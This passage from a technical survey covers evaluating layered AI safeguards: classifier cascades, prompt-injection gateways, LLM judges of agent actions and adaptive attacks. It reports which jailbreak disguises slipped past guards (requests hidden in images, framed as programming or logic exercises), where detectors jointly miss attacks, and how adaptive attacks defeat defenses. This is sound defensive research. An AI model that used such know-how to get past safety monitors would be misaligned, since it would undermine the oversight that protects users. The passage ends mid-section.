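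Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack an early version of their system. The ASR was about 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% after adding an input classifier and 0.5% after adding an output classifier. This design adds components cumulatively in one order, so it has the limits described earlier. The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which may explain much of the large drop at the input classifier. A later version, for chemical weapons, cut the ASR on automated attacks from 86% to under 5% while raising refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This is strong evidence that the two classifiers together reduce the ASR with a tolerable increase in refusals, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

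Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four successive systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They defined a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
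| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, cheap then expensive | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe of the model's internal signals | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The second system had fewer vulnerabilities per query than the first and also refused less, so a stricter threshold can't explain its advantage. The fourth system refused more than the third, so a stricter threshold might explain part of its lower vulnerability rate. The researchers set the first two systems to each refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations, but their refusal rates in production differed almost twofold.

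Chance is a bigger problem, because even if the first and fourth systems were equally vulnerable per query, a split at least as favorable to the fourth as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the third faced different questions and payment terms. The ranking by robustness is therefore much less certain than the cost savings, which are not in doubt.

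The paper's offline tests are better evidence about individual components. Cunningham and colleagues tested different classifiers on the same set of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of the same public conversations. A weighted average of the scores from the probe and a small external classifier worked substantially better than either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers, whose errors were more alike. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which slightly favors the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well. The classifiers' refusal rates were still not fully matched, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

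## Replacing a component's verdict instead of removing it

Classifiers are easy to compare on the same recorded exchanges when each one reads all of them. In a cascade, however, a later stage receives only what the earlier stages pass to it. In the first of Anthropic's two-stage systems, described by Cunningham and colleagues, a low-compute classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a classifier that uses more compute. Because a flag from the first classifier never causes a refusal by itself, that classifier can flag far more traffic than users would accept having refused.

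If an experimenter switches off the second classifier to measure its contribution, the exchanges flagged by the first classifier still need a verdict. If the system allows them, the two classifiers together stop nothing, so the second classifier gets credit for every attack the pair used to stop. If the system blocks them, it stops every attack the first classifier flagged but also refuses about 10% of traffic, so the second classifier gets credit for reducing refusals.

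The choice of first stage matters too. *Escalate or Close* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on websites that flags 99% of path traversal attacks (requests for files outside a site's public folders), although its training data included none. The researchers then added a first stage that needed less compute and forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to the detector. They set the detector's threshold so that the pair flagged about 5% of harmless requests. The pair caught 19% of path traversal attacks when the first stage was a simple model of short text sequences, 79% when it was a small neural model, and 97% when it was a set of fixed rules. However, the rules gave most authentication bypasses a score of zero, and the pair that used them caught only 29% of those attacks.

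### What "off" means

Commercial products differ in how they handle a missing check. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. In OpenAI's toolkit, a guardrail that fails to run reports by default that it found nothing, which the documentation calls "Fail-Safe" mode. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, a check that developers can attach to a language-model gateway, blocks the request by default if the checking service is unreachable, according to its guide. An ablation that disconnects the service would make the first two checks look valuable against attacks and the third look almost useless.

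In *Deletion, Substitution, Repair and Transplant*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) switched off one stage of BARBICAN, a gateway that screens what passes between a language model and its tools. BARBICAN's early stages score each prompt and send those they can't decide on to an arbitration stage, where a small neural classifier labels them "malicious" or "harmless". No human reviews the unresolved cases, so the gateway blocks them unless the remaining evidence of an attack is weak.

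The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and 7,453 reached the arbitration stage. When the researchers switched the stage off, the gateway allowed those prompts, subject to later checks. A later step still blocked 6,767 of them, and the other 686 got through. The full gateway had also allowed 12 of those 686, so 674 decisions changed. Of these, 673 were attacks that the full gateway had stopped. A conventional ablation table would credit the classifier with all 673. If "off" had meant blocking the prompts instead, only the decisions on the 12 prompts that the full gateway allowed could have changed.

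### Overwriting, repairing and replacing

The four operations that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish measure different things:

| Operation | What the experimenter does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the component off | The component together with the routing and rules that exist only because of it |
| Substitution | Runs the component but overwrites its verdict with a constant | The influence of the verdicts alone |
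| Repair | Corrects a fault in the component | Whether the system responds to better verdicts |
| Transplant | Puts a different, separately tested component in the same place | The same, without needing a fault to correct |

Substitution is most informative when each possible verdict is tried as the constant. Setting every classifier verdict in BARBICAN's arbitration stage to "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while setting every verdict to "harmless" changed 140, all for the worse. The two groups don't overlap, so the classifier's verdicts can affect at most 152 decisions, or 0.6% of the total. Always answering "malicious" also makes the classifier unnecessary, which cut the average time per request from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds.

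The classifier could be repaired because its fault was a wrong setting in its tokenizer, the software that splits text into units for the model. The setting had been inserting unknown-word markers between words, and the classifier's AUROC on the whole test set was 0.392, worse than guessing. Correcting the setting raised the AUROC to 0.855, but the gateway's recall (the share of attacks it blocks) fell from 80.67% to 80.34%.

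The researchers then transplanted PromptGuard 2, the Meta classifier that LlamaFirewall also uses, into the arbitration stage. It changed 16 decisions, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse. The false positive rate was 4.16% in every row of this table:

| Source of the verdicts | AUROC on the prompts the stage receives | Attacks released by the stage | Recall of the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, faulty classifier | 0.37 | 12 | 80.67% |
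| Repaired classifier | 0.79 | 53 | 80.34% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.92 | 4 | 80.74% |
| Always "malicious" | – | 0 | 80.77% |
| Always "harmless" | – | 152 | 79.55% |

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built BARBICAN themselves. This gave them the access that repair and transplant require, but it also meant they chose which experiments to run on their own system. Others can recompute the tables from the released records of each decision, but they can't yet rerun the gateway because the pair are withholding the source code until a thesis is finished. About 82% of the prompts came from the project's own generator, and the stage's verdicts affected only one decision across the 4,481 public prompts.

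Their earlier gateway has a similar problem. Its review model received 1,628 inputs, 93% of them attacks. Always answering "malicious" would have corrected 70 decisions and made 66 others wrong. Both gateways come from the same group, so they are not fully independent examples.

### The most a stage can gain

A short derivation explains why a much better classifier made so little difference. It starts with a stage that always returns "malicious", so the system blocks everything the stage receives. Changing one verdict to "harmless" matters only if the rest of the system would then release that input. Releasing it corrects an error if the input is harmless and introduces one if it is an attack.

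Let A be the number of attacks that a "harmless" verdict would release, and H the number of harmless inputs it would release. Then:

Most decisions the verdicts can change = A + H

Most correct decisions they can add to "always malicious" = H

Most correct decisions they can lose = A

This assumes that the verdict on one input doesn't affect how the system treats another.

In a hypothetical cascade, a reviewer model receives 160 attacks and 40 harmless inputs. A "malicious" verdict always blocks the input. A "harmless" verdict releases the input only if it contains no tool-call request, which is true of 40 attacks (A = 40) and 10 harmless inputs (H = 10).

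| Verdicts | Attacks let through | Harmless inputs blocked | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "malicious" | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Always "harmless" | 40 | 30 | 130 |
| Reviewer that is right 70% of the time | 12 | 33 | 155 |
| Reviewer that is right 90% of the time | 4 | 31 | 165 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0 | 30 | 170 |
| Stage deleted, all inputs allowed | 160 | 0 | 40 |

Deleting the 90% reviewer would lose 125 correct decisions, but the reviewer makes only 5 more correct decisions than a single line of code that always answers "malicious". The 70% reviewer does worse than that line of code. If a team counts a missed attack and a false positive as equally bad, and the reviewer is equally accurate on malicious and benign inputs, its accuracy must exceed A / (A + H), here 80%, to be more useful than that line of code.

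In BARBICAN, the gateway made the same 520 false positives whether every verdict was "malicious" or "harmless". All 152 releasable prompts were therefore attacks, so A is 152 and H is zero. No classifier in that position, even a perfect one, could beat "always malicious". The repaired classifier lowered recall because it returned "harmless" for 2,747 prompts instead of 1,342, and in the few cases where a "harmless" verdict changed the gateway's decision, the verdict was always wrong.

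Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the share of attacks among the inputs that a stage receives, which was 96.8% for BARBICAN's arbitration stage. That share gives a looser limit on what the verdicts could add. The stage received 237 harmless prompts, so its verdicts could have added at most 237 correct decisions, if the gateway had released all of them. The share is useful, but a more even mix doesn't guarantee that the verdicts matter. On a separate set of prompts taken directly from public collections, the arbitration stage received 323 inputs, of which only 44% were attacks. PromptGuard 2 correctly returned "harmless" for 114 of them, and the gateway blocked all 114 anyway. Counting the releasable inputs takes one extra run and reveals both problems.

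The gap between deletion and substitution also depends on how a deployment enforces the status "allow_limited". Most of the releases went through this status, which BARBICAN treats as permission to proceed. If a deployment blocked those prompts instead, deleting the stage would change no decisions, and substituting "always harmless" would change 12. The finding that the classifier hardly matters would still hold, but the large gap between 674 and 140 would disappear.

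### Better components in worse systems

The position of the stage matters more than the quality of the classifier. Putting PromptGuard 2 in an earlier stage, which scores the meaning of each prompt and helps route it, changed 1,015 decisions, 577 of them for the better. Recall rose to 81.31%, and the false positive rate fell to 3.69%.

The limit on the arbitration stage holds only for the configuration that produced it. When PromptGuard 2 was already in the earlier stage, adding it to the arbitration stage changed 777 decisions instead of 16, and 724 of those changes were new errors. The new scores from the earlier stage allowed a "harmless" verdict to release a prompt, which happened 735 times. A team that had measured the arbitration stage only once and dismissed it as irrelevant would have missed this interaction.

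A transplant can also reveal a problem in the rest of the stack. On the public prompts, PromptGuard 2 by itself caught 78.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 16.9%. With PromptGuard 2 inside BARBICAN's earlier stage, the gateway caught 45.4% at a similar false positive rate of 17.1%, so it was missing attacks that the classifier would have caught alone.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) found similar effects in a program that captions images in three steps. One component lists the objects in the image, a second writes candidate captions from the list, and a third picks the best. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output by hand instead of building better components, then ran the rest of the program on the corrected version. Correcting the three components improved the system by 18%, 3% and 27% respectively. The designers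 had expected the first component to matter more than the third.

Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer, the second component, which rated a bear in glasses as unlikely, wrote about a person instead. Retraining the later components may not solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports cases, including one in a system that detects cars and pedestrians, in which improving one model worsened the models that relied on it even after they were retrained.

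A team testing a defense stack can use the method of Nushi and colleagues with little extra work, because its test inputs already have labels. Replacing a component's verdicts with the correct labels directly measures how much the stack could gain from improving that component, before anyone spends months on a better classifier. For BARBICAN's arbitration stage, the correct labels would have produced the same result as "always malicious", a gain of 12 decisions.

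### When deletion and substitution agree

Deleting a stage doesn't always exaggerate its contribution. If the system releases every input that gets a "harmless" verdict, deleting the stage and allowing its inputs is the same as answering "harmless" every time. If the inputs are evenly split between harmful and harmless, either constant verdict is wrong about half the time, so an accurate classifier can do much better than both.

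In a stack without routing, where every check reads every input and any check can block, removing a check is also equivalent to overwriting its verdict with "harmless". LLM Guard, an open-source set of scanners, works this way. It caught 57.9% of the attacks in the public set with all its scanners on and 26.6% without its injection scanner. The difference of 31.3 percentage points is what the injection scanner adds to the others, with no routing effects included.

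BARBICAN also has such a component. After the main stages allow a prompt, an undocumented step can still block it because of earlier warning signs. This step receives 15,605 prompts, 23% of them attacks, and blocks 1,221, of which 94% are attacks. Deleting it reduced detections by 1,146, more than deleting the arbitration stage did. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated that blocking 1,221 of the same prompts at random would have caught 278 attacks, while blocking all 15,605 would have raised the false positive rate to 100%. Which prompts the step blocks clearly matters, so the deletion figure was a fair guide in this case.

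### A check after every change

Nobody noticed BARBICAN's broken classifier because the gateway's overall scores looked normal. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that a substitution run exposes a stage that has no influence in one pass. This makes constant verdicts suitable for continuous integration, which runs automated tests after each code change. The test replays a labeled set of inputs three times, with the verdict fixed at "malicious", fixed at "harmless" and left unchanged.

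Planting faults in the invented cascade, with the reviewer that is right 90% of the time, shows which kinds of failure such a test can catch:

| Planted fault | Decisions that differ between the two constants | Reviewer compared with "always malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 more correct |
| Reviewer is stuck on "malicious" | 50 | Identical |
| Release rule ignores every "harmless" verdict | 0 | Identical |
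| Reviewer's accuracy falls to 70% | 50 | 5 fewer correct |
| First stage allows 30 attacks that it should send for review | 50 | 5 more correct |

Comparing the two constants reveals only the broken release rule, because both bypass the reviewer. The stuck reviewer and the drop in accuracy show up only when the team also compares the reviewer's real verdicts with "always malicious". Neither comparison reveals the last fault, because the 30 attacks (taken here from those that no verdict could release) never reach the reviewer and so get through in all three runs. Recording how many inputs reach each stage would reveal it, because the number reaching the reviewer would drop from 200 to 170.

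The real tokenizer fault shows another limit. Setting every verdict to "malicious" gave identical decisions before and after the repair, and setting them to "harmless" gave the same decisions on all but one prompt. The test would have shown the team that the arbitration stage had almost no influence, but not that its classifier was broken. Comparing the real verdicts with "always malicious" would have been misleading, since the faulty classifier was 12 decisions worse than the constant and the repaired one was 53 worse. Comparing tokenizer outputs directly is a better test here. The team ran the corrected tokenizer and the training tokenizer on 20 short texts, and their outputs matched on all 20. Running the same comparison earlier would have exposed the fault.

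### Constants in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they disable part of a neural network. The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces the part's output with zeros. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that this causes two kinds of damage. The model loses the information that the part carried, and it may also receive misleading information because later parts treat the zeros as a signal about the input, which they call "spoofing". Only the damage from the loss of information measures what the part contributes.

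Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the component's average output, and 18% as much as its output on another random input, so most of what the older methods measured was spoofing.

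*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly explains that zeros are harsher than averages because zeros can push later components outside the range they normally work in. With zeros, the researchers had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance. Zeroing is still used, for example in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which notes that it also removes the component's effect on every later layer.

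The comparison with defense stacks is close but not exact. A stage that returns one of two verdicts has only two constants to try, so finding the better one needs no search. For BARBICAN's arbitration stage, the better constant is "always malicious", and the original classifier's contribution was slightly negative when measured against it. Each constant is also a verdict that the rest of the gateway handles routinely, whereas a row of zeros may be unlike anything a neural network has processed before.

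A long run of identical verdicts can still be abnormal. BARBICAN lowers its thresholds for any user who has had more than 62.5% of requests stopped, and the test sent all its prompts as one user. When the researchers made the undocumented late step block everything it received, this rule took effect before the first measured prompt. The number of prompts reaching the arbitration stage doubled to 14,944, and 13,934 final decisions changed. To measure a verdict's direct effect, a team has to reset this kind of user history between prompts or calculate the result from stored records.

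## What stored verdicts show about who blocked and who missed

A team that saves every component's verdict on every test input can count how many attacks each component blocked and check whether two components miss the same ones, without rerunning the attacks. Block counts are easier to get than overlaps in misses, but they are also easier to misread.

### Separating a guard's blocks from the model's refusals

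When an assistant declines a harmful request, either a filter blocked the request or the model itself refused. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish the two, but the stored responses often do, because a filter placed before the model usually replies to a blocked request with a fixed text. The model never receives that request, so no response can be both a block and a refusal by the model.

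In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guard's blocks from the guarded models' own refusals. They counted a response as a block only if it matched the guard's fixed text exactly, because a looser match would also have included refusals in the model's own words. A language model then judged which of the other responses were refusals.

Guard's share of refusals = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

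WildGuard, a text-only classifier, ran in front of two open models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test had 100 harmful requests. In some tests the requests were plain text inside images, and in others they were text disguised as programming exercises or formal logic problems.

| What WildGuard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
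| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 and 91 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% figure came from an evaluation mistake. Test software often stores the attack next to the original benchmark request, and here it passed the original to the guard, which would not have that text in deployment. The ASR was 1% with this mistake and 25% to 48% without it. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test systems and found that the mistake would be easy to make, but they found no published result that it had inflated. A team can check for it by logging the exact text that each component receives.

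WildGuard's 0% is a real weakness, since it blocked all 100 harmful requests when they arrived as plain text and none when they arrived as images. It also let through all 200 harmless image requests, so it classified every image request as harmless. This was hard to see from the refusal totals on InternVL3-8B, where the assistant refused 91 of the 100 harmful image requests behind WildGuard and all 100 behind GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that does read images. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of those 100 refusals, while WildGuard produced none of the 91.

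The middle figure depends on what counts as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that WildGuard produced a minority of the refusals when it read what the attacker sent. But some responses refused and then partly complied. When the attack was disguised as a programming exercise, 13 of InternVL3-8B's 34 refusals also counted as harmful answers. Leaving those out raises WildGuard's share of the refusals from 45% to 57%, the same share as on Pixtral-12B. With the logic disguise, WildGuard still accounts for a minority of the refusals on both models.

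Some refusals in a log may also come from a source that the log doesn't identify. The study counts empty responses as refusals, and in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's own filter returned empty responses for 82% to 93% of the prompts disguised as programming exercises. A count with only two categories would include these among the model's refusals.

### Why the share is not an effect

A guard's share of refusals depends on which component acted first. It doesn't show what would have happened without the guard, because the model might have refused the same requests. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction themselves, and their results with undisguised text show how much it matters:

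| Plain text requests, out of 100 | InternVL3-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model with no guard | 96 | 14 |
| Successful attacks with no guard | 5 | 45 |
| Blocked by WildGuard | 100 | 100 |
| Successful attacks with WildGuard | 0 | 0 |

WildGuard accounts for 100% of refusals when placed in front of either model, but it lowers the attack success rate by 5 points on one and 45 points on the other.

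The number of blocks does set an upper limit on the effect. If a guard can only block, and the model treats the remaining requests as before, then:

Fall in ASR = share of attacks blocked × share of those that would have succeeded

For disguised requests, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 attacks and the ASR fell by 9 to 20 points, so between a third and two-thirds of the blocked attacks would otherwise have succeeded. These fractions are rough. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment, the number of blocks barely changed, but the ASR fell by 14 to 28 points.

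The log contains only the share of attacks the guard blocked. To find out how many of those would have succeeded, a team can send just the blocked attacks to the model in a test environment and judge the answers. That takes about 30 extra requests here, compared with 100 for a full run without the guard.

### The rate at which two detectors both miss

How much one detector adds to another depends on how often both miss the same attack, which is called co-failure.

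Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that the two detectors miss. For each attack, let X₁ be 1 if the first detector misses it and 0 if not, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives:

Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

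Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. If φ is zero, the formula reduces to p₁p₂, the earlier multiplication rule for independent layers. If φ is positive, more attacks get past both detectors than that rule predicts.

Adding the second detector to the first lowers the miss rate from p₁ to the joint rate.

### Rules and judges on 560 harmful actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured co-failure among five checks on the actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database or sending a password to a public site. One check is a rule layer, which compares the action's text with 174 patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. All five checks gave a verdict on 1,119 actions, 560 of which a correct check would block.

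A check can also answer "review", which refers the action to a person. The figures below count that as a catch.

| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 |

Opus alone misses 59 of the 560 actions. Adding Haiku reduces the misses to 29, while adding the rules instead reduces them to 7, even though the rules alone miss more actions (75) than Haiku alone (59).

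When every check judges every input and any one check can block it, one table of verdicts gives the miss rate for all 32 combinations of the five checks, without a separate run for each combination. A team can calculate removal effects, main effects and Shapley values from that table, provided that switching one check on or off doesn't change what another receives.

Yang summarizes each stack as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the measured joint miss rate:

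n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The typical miss rate g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, or √(p₁p₂) for two layers. Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so g is 10.5% and n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.49). The two judges are equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. For the rules and Opus, g is 11.9% and n is 2.06 (95% interval 1.72 to 2.48).

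Each pair of judges was worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while pairing the rules with one judge was worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Using judges from different companies made little difference. GPT-5.5 paired with a DeepSeek judge was worth 1.38 layers, though this pair was tested on a smaller set.

The gap between the two kinds of pair also held up when Yang collected new verdicts from fixed model versions, although individual miss rates did not. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, mostly because the new run used an older version. (Version records had also shown that the provider answered 50 of Opus's 112 original batches with a different model from the one requested.)

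Calling the rules and judges independent would still be too strong. Yang specified an independence test before collecting the new verdicts, and none of the rule pairs passed it after correction for multiple tests. On another team's set of risky programs, where every check missed most cases, the rule pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

The rules also had an advantage on most of the 560 actions, because Yang, who built the system they belong to, tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after testing on another. They missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of those sets, but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas they weren't written for. A check that misses half of all attacks will let through about half of those its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent.

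### An upgrade that caught nothing new

Yang also tested an extra pack of rules for cloud services. When referrals to a person are counted as misses, the pack lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, a 20% relative reduction. A test of the rule layer alone would have shown a clear improvement.

Adding the pack to any three of the four judges had no effect, because it caught no harmful action that all three had missed. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions by itself, but it caught two or three that got past each group of three judges. The pack's result rests on fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that better rules are usually redundant. Still, the better rules did not improve the stack, just as repairing BARBICAN's classifier did not improve its stack.

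The pack also lowered the layer scores for the rules paired with each judge. On the third set of actions, the score with Haiku fell from 2.03 to 1.81, although the pair jointly missed the same number of actions as before. The rules were catching more of the actions the judge already caught, so the judge also missed a larger share of the actions the rules still missed. Because the score can fall even when the rules improve, a team should look at the number of joint misses first.

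Overlap between two detectors' false alarms is an advantage because together they block fewer harmless actions. On 246 harmless actions, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, 6 of them on the same actions. Together they would block 28 harmless actions, compared with about 33 if their errors were independent. Overlap between misses is a disadvantage because more attacks get past both detectors, so misses and false alarms need separate correlation figures.

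### Is asking a person a catch or a miss?

GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other check. Its apparent value depends heavily on how the evaluator counts those verdicts.

| Result | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's misses | 8 | 55 |
| Opus's misses | 59 | 61 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 catches that all three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
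| Layer scores for GPT-5.5 with each Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

Yang reports that the choice of rule reversed five conclusions, always in favor of the judge that referred more actions. "Reversed" is a little strong for some of them. GPT-5.5 has the fewest misses of the four judges under either rule, but its lead over Opus shrinks from 51 actions to 6. The apparent benefit of mixing judges from different companies shrinks by about half.

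Whether a "review" verdict should count as a catch or a miss depends on what happens after the referral. It is a catch if the system holds the action until a person decides and that person usually decides correctly, but a miss if the action goes ahead and someone reads the log afterward. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reports every result both ways. An evaluator who does the same should also count referrals of harmless actions, since a judge that refers everything would otherwise get a perfect score when referrals count as catches.

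### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers encountered co-failure decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They used 27 programs written by students at two universities, each of which decided whether simulated radar readings justified launching an interceptor. Every program was right on more than 99% of a million random tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, based on the paper's statistics.

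Some of the shared faults came from the same mistake. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

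Eckhardt and Lee had described this mathematically in 1985. In terms of attacks, let θ be the probability that a detector built in a certain way misses a given attack. If two such detectors make independent errors on each attack, both miss it with probability θ². Averaging over all attacks gives:

Joint miss rate = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The detectors fail together more often than p² whenever some attacks are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard, with a 70% chance of getting past each detector, and the rest have a 4% chance. Each detector then misses 10.6% of attacks, and both miss 5.0%. These rates almost exactly match the pattern of Haiku and Opus, even though the two hypothetical detectors have no particular flaw in common.

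Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance:

Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

If the second detector in the example struggled with a different tenth of the attacks, both would miss only 0.7%, less than the 1.1% for independent detectors. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the earlier of the two models applies in practice to teams that choose their own methods, and the later one to teams required to work differently. A rule layer next to a language model is closer to the second case than two language models are.

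Even so, a difference in method does not guarantee independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers have to assess the dependence in each system, and that this is hard. Forcing teams to differ can also cause problems. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 aircraft because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

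### Hard inputs or a shared flaw

A team choosing its next check needs only the joint miss rate, but the cause matters if the team wants to reduce how often its judges miss the same actions. If two judges share a flaw, such as trusting any action that claims to be a test, changing the instructions of one might help it catch actions the other misses. Changing the instructions probably won't help if the actions are simply hard to classify.

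Yang tried to determine whether the judges' extra co-failure came from difficult actions or a shared flaw. The difficulty rating for each action was based on how many of the other checks missed it. Difficulty could explain between 31.8% and 61.8% of the extra co-failure, depending on which checks supplied the rating and how "review" counted. The data therefore can't settle the question, and because the ratings are crude, the unexplained part is not evidence of a shared flaw.

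Yang also tested whether disguised commands might fool several judges at once. Actions that used encoding or another indirect form got past both judges in a pair less often than other actions of similar difficulty. However, at most three such actions fooled any pair, so this is weak evidence about disguises in general.

A correlation caused by difficulty also depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. Adding many easy attacks or a few very hard ones changes the variance of θ, and with it the correlation, even though the detectors stay the same.

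### Requests that later stages never receive

Yang's table of verdicts is more complete than the log of a typical deployed stack, where later checks never see a request that an earlier check blocked. Suppose Opus runs first and passes on only the actions it allows. Of the 560 harmful actions, 59 reach the next check. If that check is Haiku, it misses 29 of the 59, so its miss rate in the log is 49%, far above its real rate of 10.5%. If the next check is the rule layer, it misses 7 of the 59, or 12%, close to its real rate of 13.4%.

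The team can use such a log to work out what the second check adds behind Opus, but not what would happen if they removed Opus, because the second check never judged the 501 actions that Opus stopped.

The remedy is shadow mode, in which a component judges every input and stores its verdict, but the verdict has no effect. This requires running every check on all the traffic, which loses the compute that a cascade saves. A version that uses less compute runs the later checks on a random tenth of the blocked requests and counts each result ten times.

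Shadow mode is harder to run for checks that come after the model. An output filter can only judge an answer, so the model has to respond to a request that the stack has already blocked. If the answer includes a tool call, the system must not execute it, so what would have happened next is partly a guess. Shadow verdicts also leave out reactions elsewhere in the stack, such as BARBICAN lowering its thresholds for users with many stopped requests.

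Production logs have the further problem that nobody has labeled the traffic. Investigators can examine the requests that some check flagged, but an attack that every check missed looks like any other request. It is tempting to estimate these from the disagreements between two checks. If the checks are independent, then:

Attacks missed by both = (caught only by the first × caught only by the second) / caught by both

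For the rules and Opus, this gives 52 × 68 / 433, or about 8, close to the 7 that both missed. For Haiku and Opus, it gives 30 × 30 / 471, or about 2, but both missed 29. The estimate fails when the team most needs it, so it can't replace a labeled test set or a search of the traffic that no check flagged.

Any count of joint misses also applies only to the attacks in the log. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes between two safeguards failing on the same prompt and two safeguards being vulnerable on the same harmful behaviors when someone attacks each alone. Yang's study used actions that nobody had adapted to the checks, and Yang warns that a score near 2 offers no protection against an attacker who looks for what both checks miss.

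## Attackers who adapt to the configuration

Most of the methods described so far replay one fixed set of attacks on every configuration. Replay makes paired tests and stored verdicts possible, and the team has to develop the attacks only once. But a real attacker who fails will try something else. In an adaptive test, a person or a language model develops new attacks against each configuration, using the results of earlier attempts. The results are closer to what a determined attacker would achieve, but the work grows with the number of configurations, and the attacker's luck adds noise.

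Fixed and adaptive attacks can give very different results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested prompt injection defenses with both. Three of the defenses that did best against fixed attacks (PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign) had ASRs of up to 50% against adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, because developing attacks for every case would have taken too many resources, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate the ASR on ordinary cases. Whole pipelines with an ASR of 0% under standard attacks have also failed against attacks aimed at them.

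### One safeguard, three estimates

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards, separately and together, using automated searches for prompts that would make a model comply with 100 harmful requests. The models were Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, both small and from 2023, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

One of the safeguards, the perturbation aggregator, runs the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and refuses or complies according to the majority result. Alotaibi and Ahmed also replayed the attacks from each search on other configurations, which gives three estimates of the aggregator's effect. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

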